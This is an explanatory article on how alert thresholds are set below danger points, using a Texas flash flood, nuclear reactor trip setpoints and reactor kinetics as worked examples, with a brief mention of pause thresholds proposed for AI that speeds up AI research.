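# Alert levels set below danger points: reactors, pandemics, volcanoes and automated AI research

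## Danger points, alert thresholds and the time between them

An alert level is a preset point on a hazard scale at which someone gives a warning or starts protective action. It is usually below the point at which the harm becomes hard to stop, because people and machines need time to act. Nuclear engineers build such levels into reactors, the World Health Organization has used them for pandemics, volcano observatories publish them as numbers or colours, and some AI companies have begun to write them for systems that speed up AI research. These hazards have little in common, but much of the reasoning about where to set the level is the same, and a river provides a simple example.

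A gauge at Hunt, in the hill country of central Texas, measures the height of the Guadalupe River, where summer camps line the banks. At 10 pm on 3 July 2025 the river stood at 7.63 feet, below the flood stage of 10 feet. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 the next morning, when the river had risen only to 7.69 feet. Fox 4 (2025), a broadcaster using US Geological Survey figures, reported that the river passed 10 feet by 3:00 am and 22 feet, the stage of major flooding, by 4:05. It peaked at 37.52 feet at 5:10. The flood destroyed the gauge, according to the Weather Service's *Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report* (Morris, 2025). It killed 119 people along the river, according to *The monster in the canyon* (2026), a reconstruction of the night by The Kerr County Lead, a local news outlet.

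The *danger point* is the level of a hazard beyond which nobody can reliably prevent serious harm. For the camps at Hunt, 22 feet is a fair choice. At that height, according to *Guadalupe River at Hunt*, WeatherForYou's list of flood effects by river height, the low parts of the camps flood badly and the roads near the river become extremely dangerous, so driving out is no longer a safe plan. But The Kerr County Lead reported on another occasion that the lower bridges on the river's two forks become impassable at 10 feet, so that is the danger point for a family whose only road out crosses one of them.

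An *alert threshold* is a lower level, chosen in advance, at which a warning goes out or an action starts. Flood stage can serve as one for the camps. The *margin* is the distance between the alert threshold and the danger point in the units of the measured quantity, here 12 feet. *Lead time* is the time between the alert and reaching the danger point. An alert sent as the river passed 10 feet would have had a lead time of 65 minutes. The 1:14 warning was issued before the river rose, 2 hours and 51 minutes before it reached 22 feet.

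Published lead times often end earlier than that. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for flash floods* measures lead time from the warning to the onset of the flood, and its national average includes floods that came with no warning. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) similarly measured to flood stage and estimated a lead time of 106 minutes for Hunt, according to Scripps News.

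A *false alarm* is an alert after which the harm it warned of does not come. A *missed alarm* is harm that arrives with no alert, or with one too late to act on. The July warning was the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020, and the previous eight had expired without a death, three of them in the six weeks before. Some of the eight may have been correct by forecasters' standards, since a flash flood warning counts as correct if a low crossing floods, even if nobody is hurt. Someone woken by the ninth would probably not have made that distinction. APFM, the flood-management programme of the World Meteorological Organization and the Global Water Partnership, advises against triggers that rivers reach too often, because operators and the public stop heeding them, but for urban floods it accepts a trigger at which the chance of flooding is only 30 percent. Hunt also had something close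 to a missed alarm. The first person had died by 3:30 am, and the Weather Service declared its highest alert, a Flash Flood Emergency, at 4:03, too late for anyone who would have moved only on that alert.

### Lead time against response time

*Response time* is the time needed to detect that the hazard has crossed the threshold, decide what to do and complete the protective action. An alert threshold is useful only if

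lead time > detection time + decision time + action time,

with the clock starting when the hazard crosses the threshold. A late alert uses up part of the lead time before anyone has heard it.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), a technical letter on flood warning, breaks the sum down further. It defines the greatest possible warning time as the time from the start of the rain to flood stage. It then subtracts the time needed to observe the conditions, collect the data, analyse them and prepare a forecast, and get the warning out. The remainder is the actual warning time, which is all the time residents have to act.

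Several terms in this sum went wrong at once on the night at Hunt, even though walking to higher ground takes minutes and the warning came nearly three hours before the gauge read 22 feet. The South Fork, where Camp Mystic stands and where the first person died, had no stream gauge, so the times at Hunt overstate how long people upstream had. The public forecast that evening was for 1 to 3 inches of rain, with up to 7 in places, but the South Fork received 7 to 12, most of it in three hours. According to The Kerr County Lead, the inspector general found that Weather Service staff could not reach county officials by telephone because emergency dispatchers were taking 87 calls from the Hunt area in a single hour. A design that assumed the usual time for a telephone call would have been wrong that night.

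Makers of industrial control systems guard against this by designing for the slowest case. A Siemens manual, *Configuring the safety program*, defines the *process safety time* as how long a plant can run uncontrolled without becoming dangerous, and requires a safety function's maximum response time to be shorter. Even that comparison can make a design look safer than it is. According to the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refinery trade magazine, process safety time begins with the original fault, whereas the safety function has only the time between its own set point and the failure. The term "operator response time" can also confuse, because EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, a definition from an association of equipment users, uses it for the time available between an alarm and the moment when action becomes necessary, rather than the time the operator takes to respond.

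### Two formulas for lead time

How much time a margin buys depends on how the quantity grows. Let A be the alert threshold and D the danger point. If the quantity rises at a constant rate r, then

lead time = (D − A) / r.

If it doubles every d, what matters is how many doublings lie between A and D. That number is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, and so

lead time = d × log₂(D/A).

Suppose the alert threshold A is 10 and the danger point D is 40, in any units, so the margin is 30. A quantity that rises by 5 a day crosses the margin in 30/5 = 6 days. A quantity that doubles every three days also takes 6 days, because going from 10 to 40 takes two doublings. If the doubling time falls to one day, the margin is still 30, but the lead time falls to 2 days. If the protective action takes four days from detection to completion, the same threshold no longer leaves enough time for it.

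| Growth from A = 10 to D = 40 | Lead time | Highest A that would give four days |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 5 a day | 6 days | 20 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 6 days | 15.9 |
| Doubles every day | 2 days | 2.5 |
| Doubles every 12 hours | 1 day | 0.16 |

The last column comes from solving each formula for A. If the hazard grows at a constant rate, each extra day of response time lowers the alert threshold by r. If it doubles in time d, each extra d of response time halves the threshold. So when a hazard doubles quickly and the response is slow, the threshold falls towards levels where the hazard is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, which leads to more false alarms.

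Estimating lead time from the growth rate at the moment of crossing also overstates it when growth is exponential. A quantity that doubles every three days is growing by about 2.3 a day as it passes an alert level of 10. If the danger point is 40, dividing the margin of 30 by 2.3 gives 13 days, but the quantity needs only two doublings to get there, which take 6 days.

Real hazards seldom follow either formula exactly. The Guadalupe rose from 10 to 22 feet in 65 minutes. After another 65 minutes, it would have been at 34 feet if it had kept rising at a constant rate, or 48 feet if it had multiplied by the same factor again. It was at 37.5 feet, closer to the constant-rate figure. Both formulas also treat r and d as fixed between A and D. If growth speeds up after the level crosses A, the lead time is shorter than the one calculated from the pace at A.

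APFM warns against standard triggers, such as one metre below the "danger" level everywhere, and asks for a study of where the water leaves the channel and which roads flood first in each place. A standard margin also gives different amounts of warning, because the water may take a day to rise a metre on a broad lowland river and only a few minutes in a limestone canyon.

### Machines, duties and information

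What happens once the hazard reaches the threshold varies from one system to another, and with it the length of the response.

Some thresholds trigger a machine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the values at which a reactor's protective devices act "limiting safety system settings". NRC's *Limiting safety system settings* requires these values to be set so that automatic action, such as the familiar automatic shutdown, or trip, corrects the fault before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. In the town of Comfort, downstream of Hunt, a sensor in Cypress Creek sets off a siren when the water reaches a certain level, though firefighters can also sound it by hand (Euronews, 2025). Unlike the reactor's equipment, the siren only gives a warning, and people still have to get out of the way. They may have little time to do so. In a July 2026 flood, the river near Comfort rose from 5.46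 feet to 37.05 feet in about three hours, according to WNYC's *Flood sirens blare in South Central Texas as rivers reach perilous heights*.

Crossing other thresholds obliges a named person or office to act. Process engineers include this duty in the definition of an alarm. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands quote the definition used by ISA, a standards body for automation, which describes a signal of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The British safety regulator, HSE, goes further by including the response in the alarm itself. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a plant relies on to prevent a major accident consists of a sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment through which the response takes effect, so an absent operator is as much a failure of the system as a dead sensor. River forecasters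 also use thresholds that require action. The National Weather Service (2019) defines *action stage* as the gauge height at which somebody acts to prepare for a possible flood. The National Weather Service's glossary entry *Action Stage* adds that a local office's manual usually specifies the action, and describes a separate *alert stage* at which officials such as the county sheriff are notified.

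A threshold may also only inform people, without requiring anyone to act. The 1:14 warning sent a message to phones around Hunt and left the people who read it to decide what to do. Dub Thomas, the county's emergency management coordinator, was at home ill that night and was not following the alerts. He later told a committee of the Texas legislature that he had issued no additional alert because the Weather Service had already sent more than a dozen with similar forecasts. His reasoning makes sense if the purpose of an alert is to pass on information. It would have been harder to justify under a rule requiring the coordinator, or a named deputy, to phone the camps whenever a flash flood warning was issued.

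In practice, these thresholds differ in how much of the response time goes to deciding. When a threshold triggers a machine, its designers have already made the decision, but the machine will act on a faulty reading as readily as on a true one. When a threshold triggers a duty to act, most of the deciding has also been done beforehand, in calmer conditions, but someone must still be awake and reachable. When a threshold only informs people, each recipient starts deciding separately once the alert arrives. Partial automation helps in all of these cases. For example, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers notes that automating the recognition of a flood threat saves time in sending data, processing them and preparing the forecast.

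### Describing the present and forecasting

An alert scale can describe what a hazard is doing now or forecast what it will do, and readers easily confuse the two. Gauge heights and the flood categories based on them are descriptions. The Guadalupe reached "minor flood" at 3:00 am and was in major flood 65 minutes later. The first category was accurate at 3:00 am, but anyone who read it as a forecast would have seen no need to act.

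Two situations can also fit the same description but have very different prospects. Shortly after midnight on 20 November 2025, the gauge height at Hunt was 7.7 feet, almost the same as at the time of the July warning. In its flood warning, the National Weather Service (2025) reported that reading and forecast moderate flooding, which begins there at about 12 feet. In July, a nearly identical reading came four hours before a record crest. The difference was the rain upstream, which a scale based on river height leaves out until the water arrives.

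A forecast can therefore provide warning time that no descriptive threshold could. At Hunt it provided 106 minutes between the warning and flood stage. But UCAR, a consortium for atmospheric research, teaches forecasters that the longer a warning's lead time, the less accurate the forecast behind it. The Corps of Engineers gives the example of a small stream, where a forecast of a flood tomorrow may be timely but is unlikely to be very accurate. A descriptive threshold avoids that error, but it still depends on some assumption about the future. Whoever chose 10 feet as the alert level for a danger point of 22 feet was assuming something about how fast the river rises. That assumption is easy to overlook because the scale shows only feet.

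The same question now arises for AI research because developers use AI systems to do part of the work of building their successors. OpenAI warned in its 2023 safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, that the resulting burst of progress could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". An alert triggered only when AI fully replaces human researchers might come too late to act on. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) puts the danger point at software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, which he thinks would probably take AI able to automate more than 75 percent of research tasks. He proposes that developers pause at twice the 2020–23 pace unless strong safeguards are already in place.

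## Reactor limits and automatic shutdown settings

Nuclear engineers calculate a separate margin between the alert threshold and the danger point for each measurement that can trigger a reactor shutdown, such as coolant pressure or the number of neutrons in the core. When a reading reaches its *trip setpoint*, the protection system releases the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Operators also call this a *scram*. The setpoint must be far enough from the danger point for the rods to arrive in time, but also far enough from normal operating readings to avoid repeated needless shutdowns.

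### From a broken barrier down to normal operation

Three barriers keep the radioactive material in a typical US power reactor away from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building. Nobody knows exactly what pressure would burst a particular pipe, so operators work with a *safety limit* set below the point where a barrier would fail. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of the US government's nuclear rules, defines safety limits as limits on process variables, such as pressure, that are needed to "reasonably protect the integrity" of the barriers.

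The safety limit on coolant pressure at the Salem plant in New Jersey is 2,735 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), according to Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial study page. If pressure exceeds the limit while the reactor is running, operators have one hour to bring it back down and put the plant in hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped and the coolant still hot. If the reactor is already shut down, they have five minutes to bring the pressure back within the limit. Under section 50.36, the owner must also notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigate the cause and wait for the commission's permission before restarting.

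Engineers who design a trip treat the safety limit as the danger point. This is cautious, because a pressure slightly above 2,735 psig would probably not break anything.

The *analytical limit* is below the safety limit. It is the value at which the accident analysis assumes that the protection system acts. Analysts simulate an accident, start the protective action at that value and check that the variable peaks below the safety limit. Because instruments have errors, engineers place the *limiting trip setpoint* lower again. It is the highest setting at which the instrument would still act by the analytical limit, even if its reading were off by as much as its known errors allow. Technicians set the device to the *nominal trip setpoint*, which is at or below the limiting one. The normal operating range is below the nominal setpoint. For a variable that becomes dangerous when it falls, such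 as coolant flow, the order is reversed.

Section 50.36 requires a setpoint at which "automatic protective action will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded". Because the action must "correct" the situation, the rods must have taken effect before the limit is exceeded, and a system that has only started to act by then does not comply. In other words, the law requires lead time to exceed response time.

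### How delays enter the accident analysis

The gap between the safety limit and the analytical limit allows time for the shutdown system to respond. A pressure sensor takes a moment to register a change, the electronics take another to process the signal, and then the control rods have to travel into the core. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, the rods fall under gravity and take two or three seconds. *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011) lists process delays, instrument response times and rod insertion times among the inputs to the analytical limit. The report describes the method for the mPower, a small reactor that Babcock & Wilcox designed but never built.

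Analysts convert these seconds into units of the measured variable. Suppose that in some accident the pressure rises by 15 psi a second, and the rods stop the rise four seconds after the pressure crosses the analytical limit. The pressure climbs another 60 psi in that time, so the analytical limit has to be at least 60 psi below the safety limit. If the pressure rose twice as fast, the gap would have to be 120 psi. A single analytical limit therefore has to suit the most demanding accident for which the plant relies on that trip. Arnholt also includes modelling error in this gap, because the simulation may understate how far the pressure climbs. This calculation doesn't help with power surges that are too fast for the rods to stop.

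The result is only as accurate as the assumed delays. A sticking control rod or slow sensor would delay shutdown and use up the gap between the setpoint and the safety limit, even if the setpoint stayed the same. After refuelling, plants therefore measure how long their control rods take to fall. Section 50.36 requires tests, calibrations and inspections, known as surveillance requirements, to confirm that equipment keeps the quality needed for safe operation.

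### A worked pressure channel

Arnholt works through a sample *channel*, the chain of equipment from a sensor to the device that triggers the trip. The channel measures pressure from 100 to 1,200 psig, a span of 1,100 psi, and the danger is that the pressure rises too high. The analytical limit is 1,047.0 psig. He does not give a safety limit for the sample, so the calculation covers only the part of the margin below the analytical limit.

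The channel has several sources of error. A manufacturer guarantees a sensor's accuracy only within a tolerance, the sensor drifts with time, and heat or humidity can shift its readings. If these errors are independent of one another, they are unlikely all to reach their worst values in the same direction at once, and adding them up in full would overstate the total. Engineers instead take the square root of the sum of their squares. A *bias*, an error that always pushes the reading the same way, gets no such discount and goes on in full:

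total channel error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + bias.

Here each e is one independent error. One bias is the current that leaks from cables when an accident makes the surrounding air hot and wet. If engineers know a bias exists but not its direction, they assume the worse direction. They also add up the full values of errors that share a cause, then combine the total with the independent errors.

The sample channel has no biases and seven independent errors.

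| Source of error | Size, psi | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor accuracy | 2.75 | 7.56 |
| Sensor drift | 13.75 | 189.06 |
| Variation in power supply | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Tolerance left after calibration | 5.50 | 30.25 |
| Test equipment | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Temperature, humidity, radiation and earthquake | 27.50 | 756.25 |
| Digital protection system | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Sum | 51.84 | 985.11 |

The square root of 985.11 is 31.4 psi, against 51.8 psi for simple addition. Subtracting it from the analytical limit gives the limiting trip setpoint:

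1,047.0 − 31.4 = 1,015.6 psig.

The environmental error accounts for about three quarters of the sum of squares, so doubling the sensor's accuracy would hardly change the setpoint, but protecting the sensor better would change it considerably. If leaking cables made the sensor read 10 psi low, that bias would add the full 10 psi to the total error, whereas an independent error of the same size would add only about 1.6 psi.

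Arnholt then subtracts a further 55 psi, or 5 percent of the span, to reach the nominal trip setpoint:

1,015.6 − 55.0 = 960.6 psig.

He uses "margin" for this amount alone, not for the whole distance to the danger point. It rests on engineering judgement and makes up almost two thirds of the 86.4 psi between the analytical limit and the setpoint. He says it covers rounding errors and helps avoid spurious trips. It can hardly do the second, because lowering the setpoint on a rising variable brings it closer to normal operation and makes spurious trips more likely. Elsewhere he accepts that this margin may have to be reduced to zero when the setpoint is very near the normal operating point.

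The errors are estimates, and NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard under which each random error term must bound the true uncertainty with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence. Roughly, the stated range should contain 95 percent of the errors that such an instrument makes, and there should be enough test data to give 95 percent confidence that it does. Where there are too few data for statistics, engineers have to choose a bounding value and document their reasons.

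### Drift, allowable values and as-found tests

A setpoint may drift after a technician sets it. At intervals, technicians feed the channel a known signal and record the reading at which it trips, the *as-found* value. They compare this value with two bands around the nominal setpoint. If it falls within the narrow band, 5.5 psi either way in the sample, the channel needs no adjustment. The wider band, the *as-found tolerance*, is how far a healthy channel could plausibly have moved since the last test. Arnholt calculates it with the same square-root rule but leaves out power-supply and environmental effects, because the test takes place under normal conditions. Adding the resulting 15.1 psi to the nominal setpoint gives the *allowable value* of 975.7 psig, the highest as-found value in the sample that requires no further inquiry.

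If technicians find the channel tripping at 970 psig, they just reset it, but at 980 they must evaluate whether it still works properly. A channel tripping at 980 would still have acted in time, since that is more than 35 psi below the limiting trip setpoint. But it has moved further than its known errors explain, and the cause may still be acting. A channel found tripping at 940 psig would have acted early, but it is suspect for the same reason. The NRC therefore uses a two-sided band and requires an immediate evaluation of any channel found outside it.

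The NRC adopted the as-found tolerance as its test because many older plants had set their allowable values without a consistent, formal analysis of instrument error. A cautious engineer may want to use a large estimate of an instrument's error when calculating the setpoint, so that the trip comes early enough, but a smaller one when setting the as-found tolerance, so that the tolerance does not hide a failing instrument.

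The NRC's staff and outside parties discussed how to add up drift over a long period. The NRC's example is a sensor whose maker specifies a drift of 0.25 percent of span every six months, installed for 24 months between calibrations. Straight addition over the four periods gives 1 percent, which would be 11 psi in Arnholt's channel. The square-root rule gives 0.5 percent, or 5.5 psi. The smaller figure is right if the drift is random, as Arnholt assumes, but too low if the sensor drifts steadily in one direction.

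Before these procedures were introduced, setpoint drift led to numerous abnormal-occurrence reports from plants, according to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), the standard that the NRC endorsed. The most common reason for setpoints drifting out of compliance was that they had been chosen without enough room for instrument error and small variations in calibration. Some were equal to the limit in the plant's licence, which left no room at all. This mistake is easy to make because the licence limit comes straight from the accident analysis. In an example from NRC training material, an analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig, which then becomes a licence limit of 1,325 psig. Using the same figure as the setpoint would assume that the instrument was perfectly accurate.

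A plant's owner may now ask the NRC to approve a method for calculating setpoints instead of a list of setpoint values. Once the NRC has accepted the plant's "setpoint control program", the owner can recalculate setpoints by that method without amending the licence each time.

### Limits on the protective equipment

The setpoint calculation assumes that the equipment works and that the accident begins from expected conditions. A separate set of thresholds, called *limiting conditions for operation*, protects those assumptions. Section 50.36 defines these conditions as the lowest functional capability or performance of equipment that safe operation requires. When a plant no longer meets one, its operators must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the licence permits.

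The remedy usually has a deadline. In many US pressurised-water plants, if one of two emergency cooling trains fails, operators have 72 hours to restore it. If they cannot, they have six more hours to bring the reactor to hot standby. The deadline is a compromise, because a very short one would force many shutdowns over minor repairs and a long one would leave the plant running for weeks with no backup.

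The rule requires such a condition for anything that meets one of four criteria. They cover:

- instruments that detect significant damage to the coolant boundary and show it in the control room;
- variables and design features whose starting values the accident analysis assumes;
- equipment on the main path by which the plant would control an accident;
- anything that experience or risk calculation has shown to be significant for public safety.

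These thresholds apply to the defences, so the alarm comes while the hazard itself is still at its normal level. If a reactor's leak detector fails, the owner must provide another means of detection or shut down by a deadline, even if nothing is leaking. By contrast, no rule treated the missing stream gauge on the South Fork of the Guadalupe as a reason to act.

### Keeping false trips down

If a single sensor could shut down a reactor, a fault in that sensor could cause a needless and expensive shutdown. Plants therefore install several channels to measure the same variable and require a set number of them to agree before the reactor shuts down. To calculate the effect, suppose that over some period each channel has a 1 percent chance of signalling a trip falsely and a 1 percent chance of failing to signal a real one, and that the channels fail independently.

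| Channels that must agree | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

With two channels, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A third channel lets the designer reduce both. A fourth makes missed trips very rare and lets technicians test one channel while the other three still provide a two-of-three vote. But these figures hold only if the channels fail independently. If a technician miscalibrates all four with the same faulty test gauge, they will all make the same error.

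Canada's CANDU reactors have three channels in each shutdown system. *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error* (Laratta, 2013) describes the licensing standard for their overpower trip as a 98 percent probability that the trip comes before *dryout*, the point at which fuel loses its film of liquid water and begins to overheat. Analysts calculate that probability by requiring every channel to trip, either three of three or two of two. This is stricter than normal service, where two of the three channels are enough to trip the reactor.

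A setpoint also has to be far enough from normal operation to prevent false trips. Arnholt defines the *operating margin* as the nominal trip setpoint minus the variable's highest value in normal operation. If the pressure in his sample channel normally went no higher than 900 psig, the operating margin would be 60.6 psi. This margin has to be large enough to cover ordinary noise and small disturbances. Each psi that an engineer takes off the setpoint for safety reduces the operating margin by the same amount, unless the plant also runs at a lower pressure. An ageing reactor can run out of margin. Laratta writes that CANDU owners face reductions in power as their coolant systems age, and that they want higher trip margins to delay these reductions.

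Laratta proposes letting the setpoints move with the detector readings. CANDU reactors have many neutron detectors spread through the core, and engineers calculate fixed setpoints for them from simulated readings. The real pattern of power never quite matches the simulation, so the setpoints must include an allowance for the mismatch. Laratta would continuously scale each detector's setpoint by the ratio of its live reading to the highest live reading. If the highest detector reads 100 and has a setpoint of 120, a detector reading 80 would have a setpoint of 96. Both would then trip after a 20 percent rise in power. With a fixed setpoint of 120, the lower detector would need a 50 percent rise and would contribute little to the vote. He argues that scaling the setpoints eliminates the allowance for mismatch. However, a setpoint that follows the readings could also follow them upwards in an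 accident, or follow a faulty detector. Laratta acknowledges that his circuit needs clamps, which he leaves out of his diagram.

His scheme was one engineer's conference proposal, but many pressurised-water reactors in the United States do use moving setpoints. They continuously recalculate the setpoint for one of their temperature trips from coolant temperature, pressure and the distribution of power in the core.

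### The cost and number of unplanned shutdowns

NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally by a site for nuclear workers, lists 779 scrams in the US fleet since 2011, including 19 so far in 2026. The annual count peaked at 69 in 2013. Excluding 2026, the average is about 51 a year, or roughly one per reactor every two years. Protection systems triggered 464 of the 779. Operators started the other 315 by hand, often because they saw a reading approaching its setpoint. The tally doesn't separate spurious trips from justified ones, so it gives only an upper bound on false alarms.

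Over the last five years, units took about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. The typical outage may be shorter, since a few long repairs can raise an average considerably. NukeWorker's *Fall 2025 recap* lists 38 forced outages that season, 22 of them scrams, with a total of 171 reactor-days offline, or four and a half days per outage. Based on the same page's refuelling figures, each reactor-day offline loses about 23,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, so an average forced outage loses about 100,000. At an assumed wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the lost output is worth about $4 million. A trip caused only by a bad sensor should cost less, since there is little to repair.

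Unneeded trips also create safety risks. A scram suddenly changes the plant's temperature and pressure and relies on equipment that may not have run for months. The NRC tracks each plant's unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of sustained chain reaction, or about 80 percent of a year. It classes these scrams as "initiating events", disturbances that can lead to accidents. A designer who lowers a setpoint for safety therefore accepts more unplanned scrams, which the regulator counts as a hazard.

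### Emergency classes and Three Mile Island

The trip system protects the reactor, but warning the public is a human task. US plants classify an emergency at one of four levels, which Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, an industry fact sheet, attributes to NRC regulations. Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* describes what each one means:

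- An *unusual event* poses no threat to the public but calls for closer attention from staff at the plant and from outside agencies.
- An *alert* also poses no threat to the public, but the plant staffs its emergency facilities in case conditions get worse.
- A *site area emergency* means that functions needed to control an accident have failed or are likely to fail.
- A *general emergency* means that conditions threaten public safety, and some protective action, such as evacuation, will probably begin.

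A site area emergency covers likely failures as well as actual ones, so whoever declares it may have to judge what will happen next at the plant. To limit the need for judgement, each plant has a list of *emergency action levels*, which are preset readings and events that each correspond to an emergency class. But a person on shift still has to recognise that the plant has reached one of these levels and declare the emergency.

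The automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania worked, but about half the core still melted. At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, the pressure in the reactor rose, and about eight seconds later the control rods dropped into the core. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, but it stuck open and let coolant escape for more than two hours. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, and the operators believed that it had closed. They also cut back the emergency cooling water, which had started automatically, because a misleading level reading suggested that the system was too full.

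Supervisors declared a site emergency shortly before 7 am, after radiation alarms had begun to sound, and a general emergency at 7:24. The automatic shutdown had come eight seconds into the accident, almost three hours before the first declaration. Most of that delay occurred because nobody in the control room had recognized from the many available readings that the reactor was losing coolant.

The NRC began a formal reconsideration of emergency planning in June 1979, and the four present emergency classes date from the overhaul that followed. Since a rule change in 2011, a plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of indications being available in the control room that it has exceeded an emergency action level. The rule forbids operators to use this time as a grace period to repair the plant and avoid a declaration. After declaring an emergency, they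 have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Because the first 15 minutes begin only when the indications are available, the deadline does not limit how long a danger can go unrecognised if the instruments mislead the operators, as the valve indication did in 1979.

The NRC is revising these requirements. In 2026 it proposed a reactor rule that, its announcement says, "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The rule would let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, in which a plant demonstrates that its response works instead of following a prescribed arrangement. Power Magazine counts 17 measures in the package, which also offers alternatives to traditional safety analyses. A presidential order of May 2025 requires the commission to overhaul its rules within 18 months, and in March 2026 officials said they were on course to meet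 the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

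## Power surges too fast for a reactor's shutdown system

Control rods that take two seconds to fall can stop a power rise only if it takes at least that long to become dangerous. Most rises do, but a chain reaction can go much faster. Each fission releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, so the more fissions there are, the more follow. An epidemic grows in a similar way, but over days or weeks, while a reactor's power can double in a few thousandths of a second. In some designs, the rise in power also makes the next doubling faster. This makes a reactor surge the closest of the older hazards to AI research that speeds itself up.

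### Growth while the rods fall

Engineers describe the speed of a power rise by the *reactor period*, T. If the power starts at P₀, then after a time t it is

P(t) = P₀ exp(t/T).

*Reactor Kinetics Summary* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, defines a reactor's period as the time in which its power changes by a factor of e, or about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.69 times the period.

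Suppose the rods need two seconds to go in. With a period of ten seconds, the power grows by a factor of exp(0.2), or 1.22, before they take effect, and engineers can allow for that rise when they calculate the setpoint. With a period of ten milliseconds, a reactor that started at one watt would pass the output of the Sun after about 0.6 seconds, and the growth factor over the full two seconds would be exp(200), or about 7 × 10⁸⁶.

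No reactor can do that. The formula assumes a constant period, but the heat changes the core long before the two seconds are over. The fuel absorbs more neutrons as it warms, or the water boils, or the core blows apart. The rods determine how a slow surge ends, but the core's response to heat ends a fast one before the rods go in.

Faster rods would not help much. Even if they took only 0.2 seconds to insert, power in the ten-millisecond surge would still grow by a factor of about 485 million in that time. Lowering the setpoint would not work either, because it would have to be so far below the danger point that no instrument could measure power at that level.

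### Prompt and delayed neutrons

More than 99 percent of the neutrons from fission appear at once. These are *prompt neutrons*. The few *delayed neutrons* come from fission fragments that take seconds or longer to decay. For a CANDU reactor with fresh fuel, *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) gives the delayed fraction, written β, as 0.007 and the average delay as 12.5 seconds. A prompt neutron in the same reactor lasts about 0.001 seconds. The average over all neutrons is therefore

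0.993 × 0.001 + 0.007 × 12.5 ≈ 0.09 seconds.

Almost all of this average comes from the 0.7 percent of neutrons that arrive late. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text, uses a similar average of 0.085 seconds. Suppose each generation of neutrons is 0.05 percent larger than the last. Engineers call this surplus *reactivity*, here 0.0005. For a small surplus, the period is roughly the average neutron lifetime divided by the reactivity, or 170 seconds. If all the neutrons were prompt, the period would be 2 seconds.

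Delayed neutrons slow the growth only while the chain reaction needs them. When reactivity reaches β, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and the reactor is *prompt critical*. A simplified equation, which treats all the delayed neutrons as one group, shows what happens around that point:

reactivity = l/T + β/(1 + λT).

Here l is the lifetime of a prompt neutron and λ is the decay rate of the fragments, about 0.08 per second. The second term cannot exceed β, so once reactivity is well above β, the first term has to supply the rest, and the period falls to about l/(reactivity − β). The table uses β = 0.007 and l = 0.00006 seconds, the lifetime implied by a training example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

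| Reactivity as a share of β | Period |
|---|---|
| 7% | 163 seconds |
| 50% | 12.5 seconds |
| 90% | 1.5 seconds |
| 100% | 0.33 seconds |
| 110% | 0.08 seconds |
| 171% | 0.012 seconds |

As reactivity rises from 90 to 110 percent of β, the reactor's period shortens about eighteenfold. An operator who judged the danger from the reactor's behavior at half of β would badly underestimate it. The CANDU supplement rules out any operation in which reactivity approaches β.

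How fast power grows in a prompt-critical reactor also depends on the reactor's design. Prompt neutrons last much longer in a CANDU than in the table's example. In *CANDU Fundamentals*, a surplus of 0.0005 acting on prompt neutrons alone gives a period of two seconds, so power rises by 65 percent in the first second. That rise is dangerous, but slow enough that a shutdown system could still affect it.

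### Trips on the rate of rise

A protection system can act on the reactor's period, T, as well as on its power. An instrument takes the logarithm of the neutron signal and measures its slope over time, which is 1/T at any power. It can therefore detect a fast rise while the power is still very low.

Suppose a reactor is starting up at 0.001 percent of full power with a period of five seconds. A level trip set at 110 percent power would not act for 58 seconds, and power would climb to about 164 percent during the two seconds the rods take to insert. A rate trip that took three seconds to detect the short period would have the rods in after five seconds, with power still below 0.003 percent. The rate trip has less of an advantage near full power, because power is already close to the level trip's setting.

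At low power, however, the rate trip is prone to false alarms. If a detector counts 100 neutrons in a second, the count typically varies by about 10 by chance, so two successive counts differ by about 14 percent. That looks like a period of seven seconds even though the power is steady. With a million counts, the difference is only 0.14 percent. Averaging over a longer time removes much of the noise but delays the trip.

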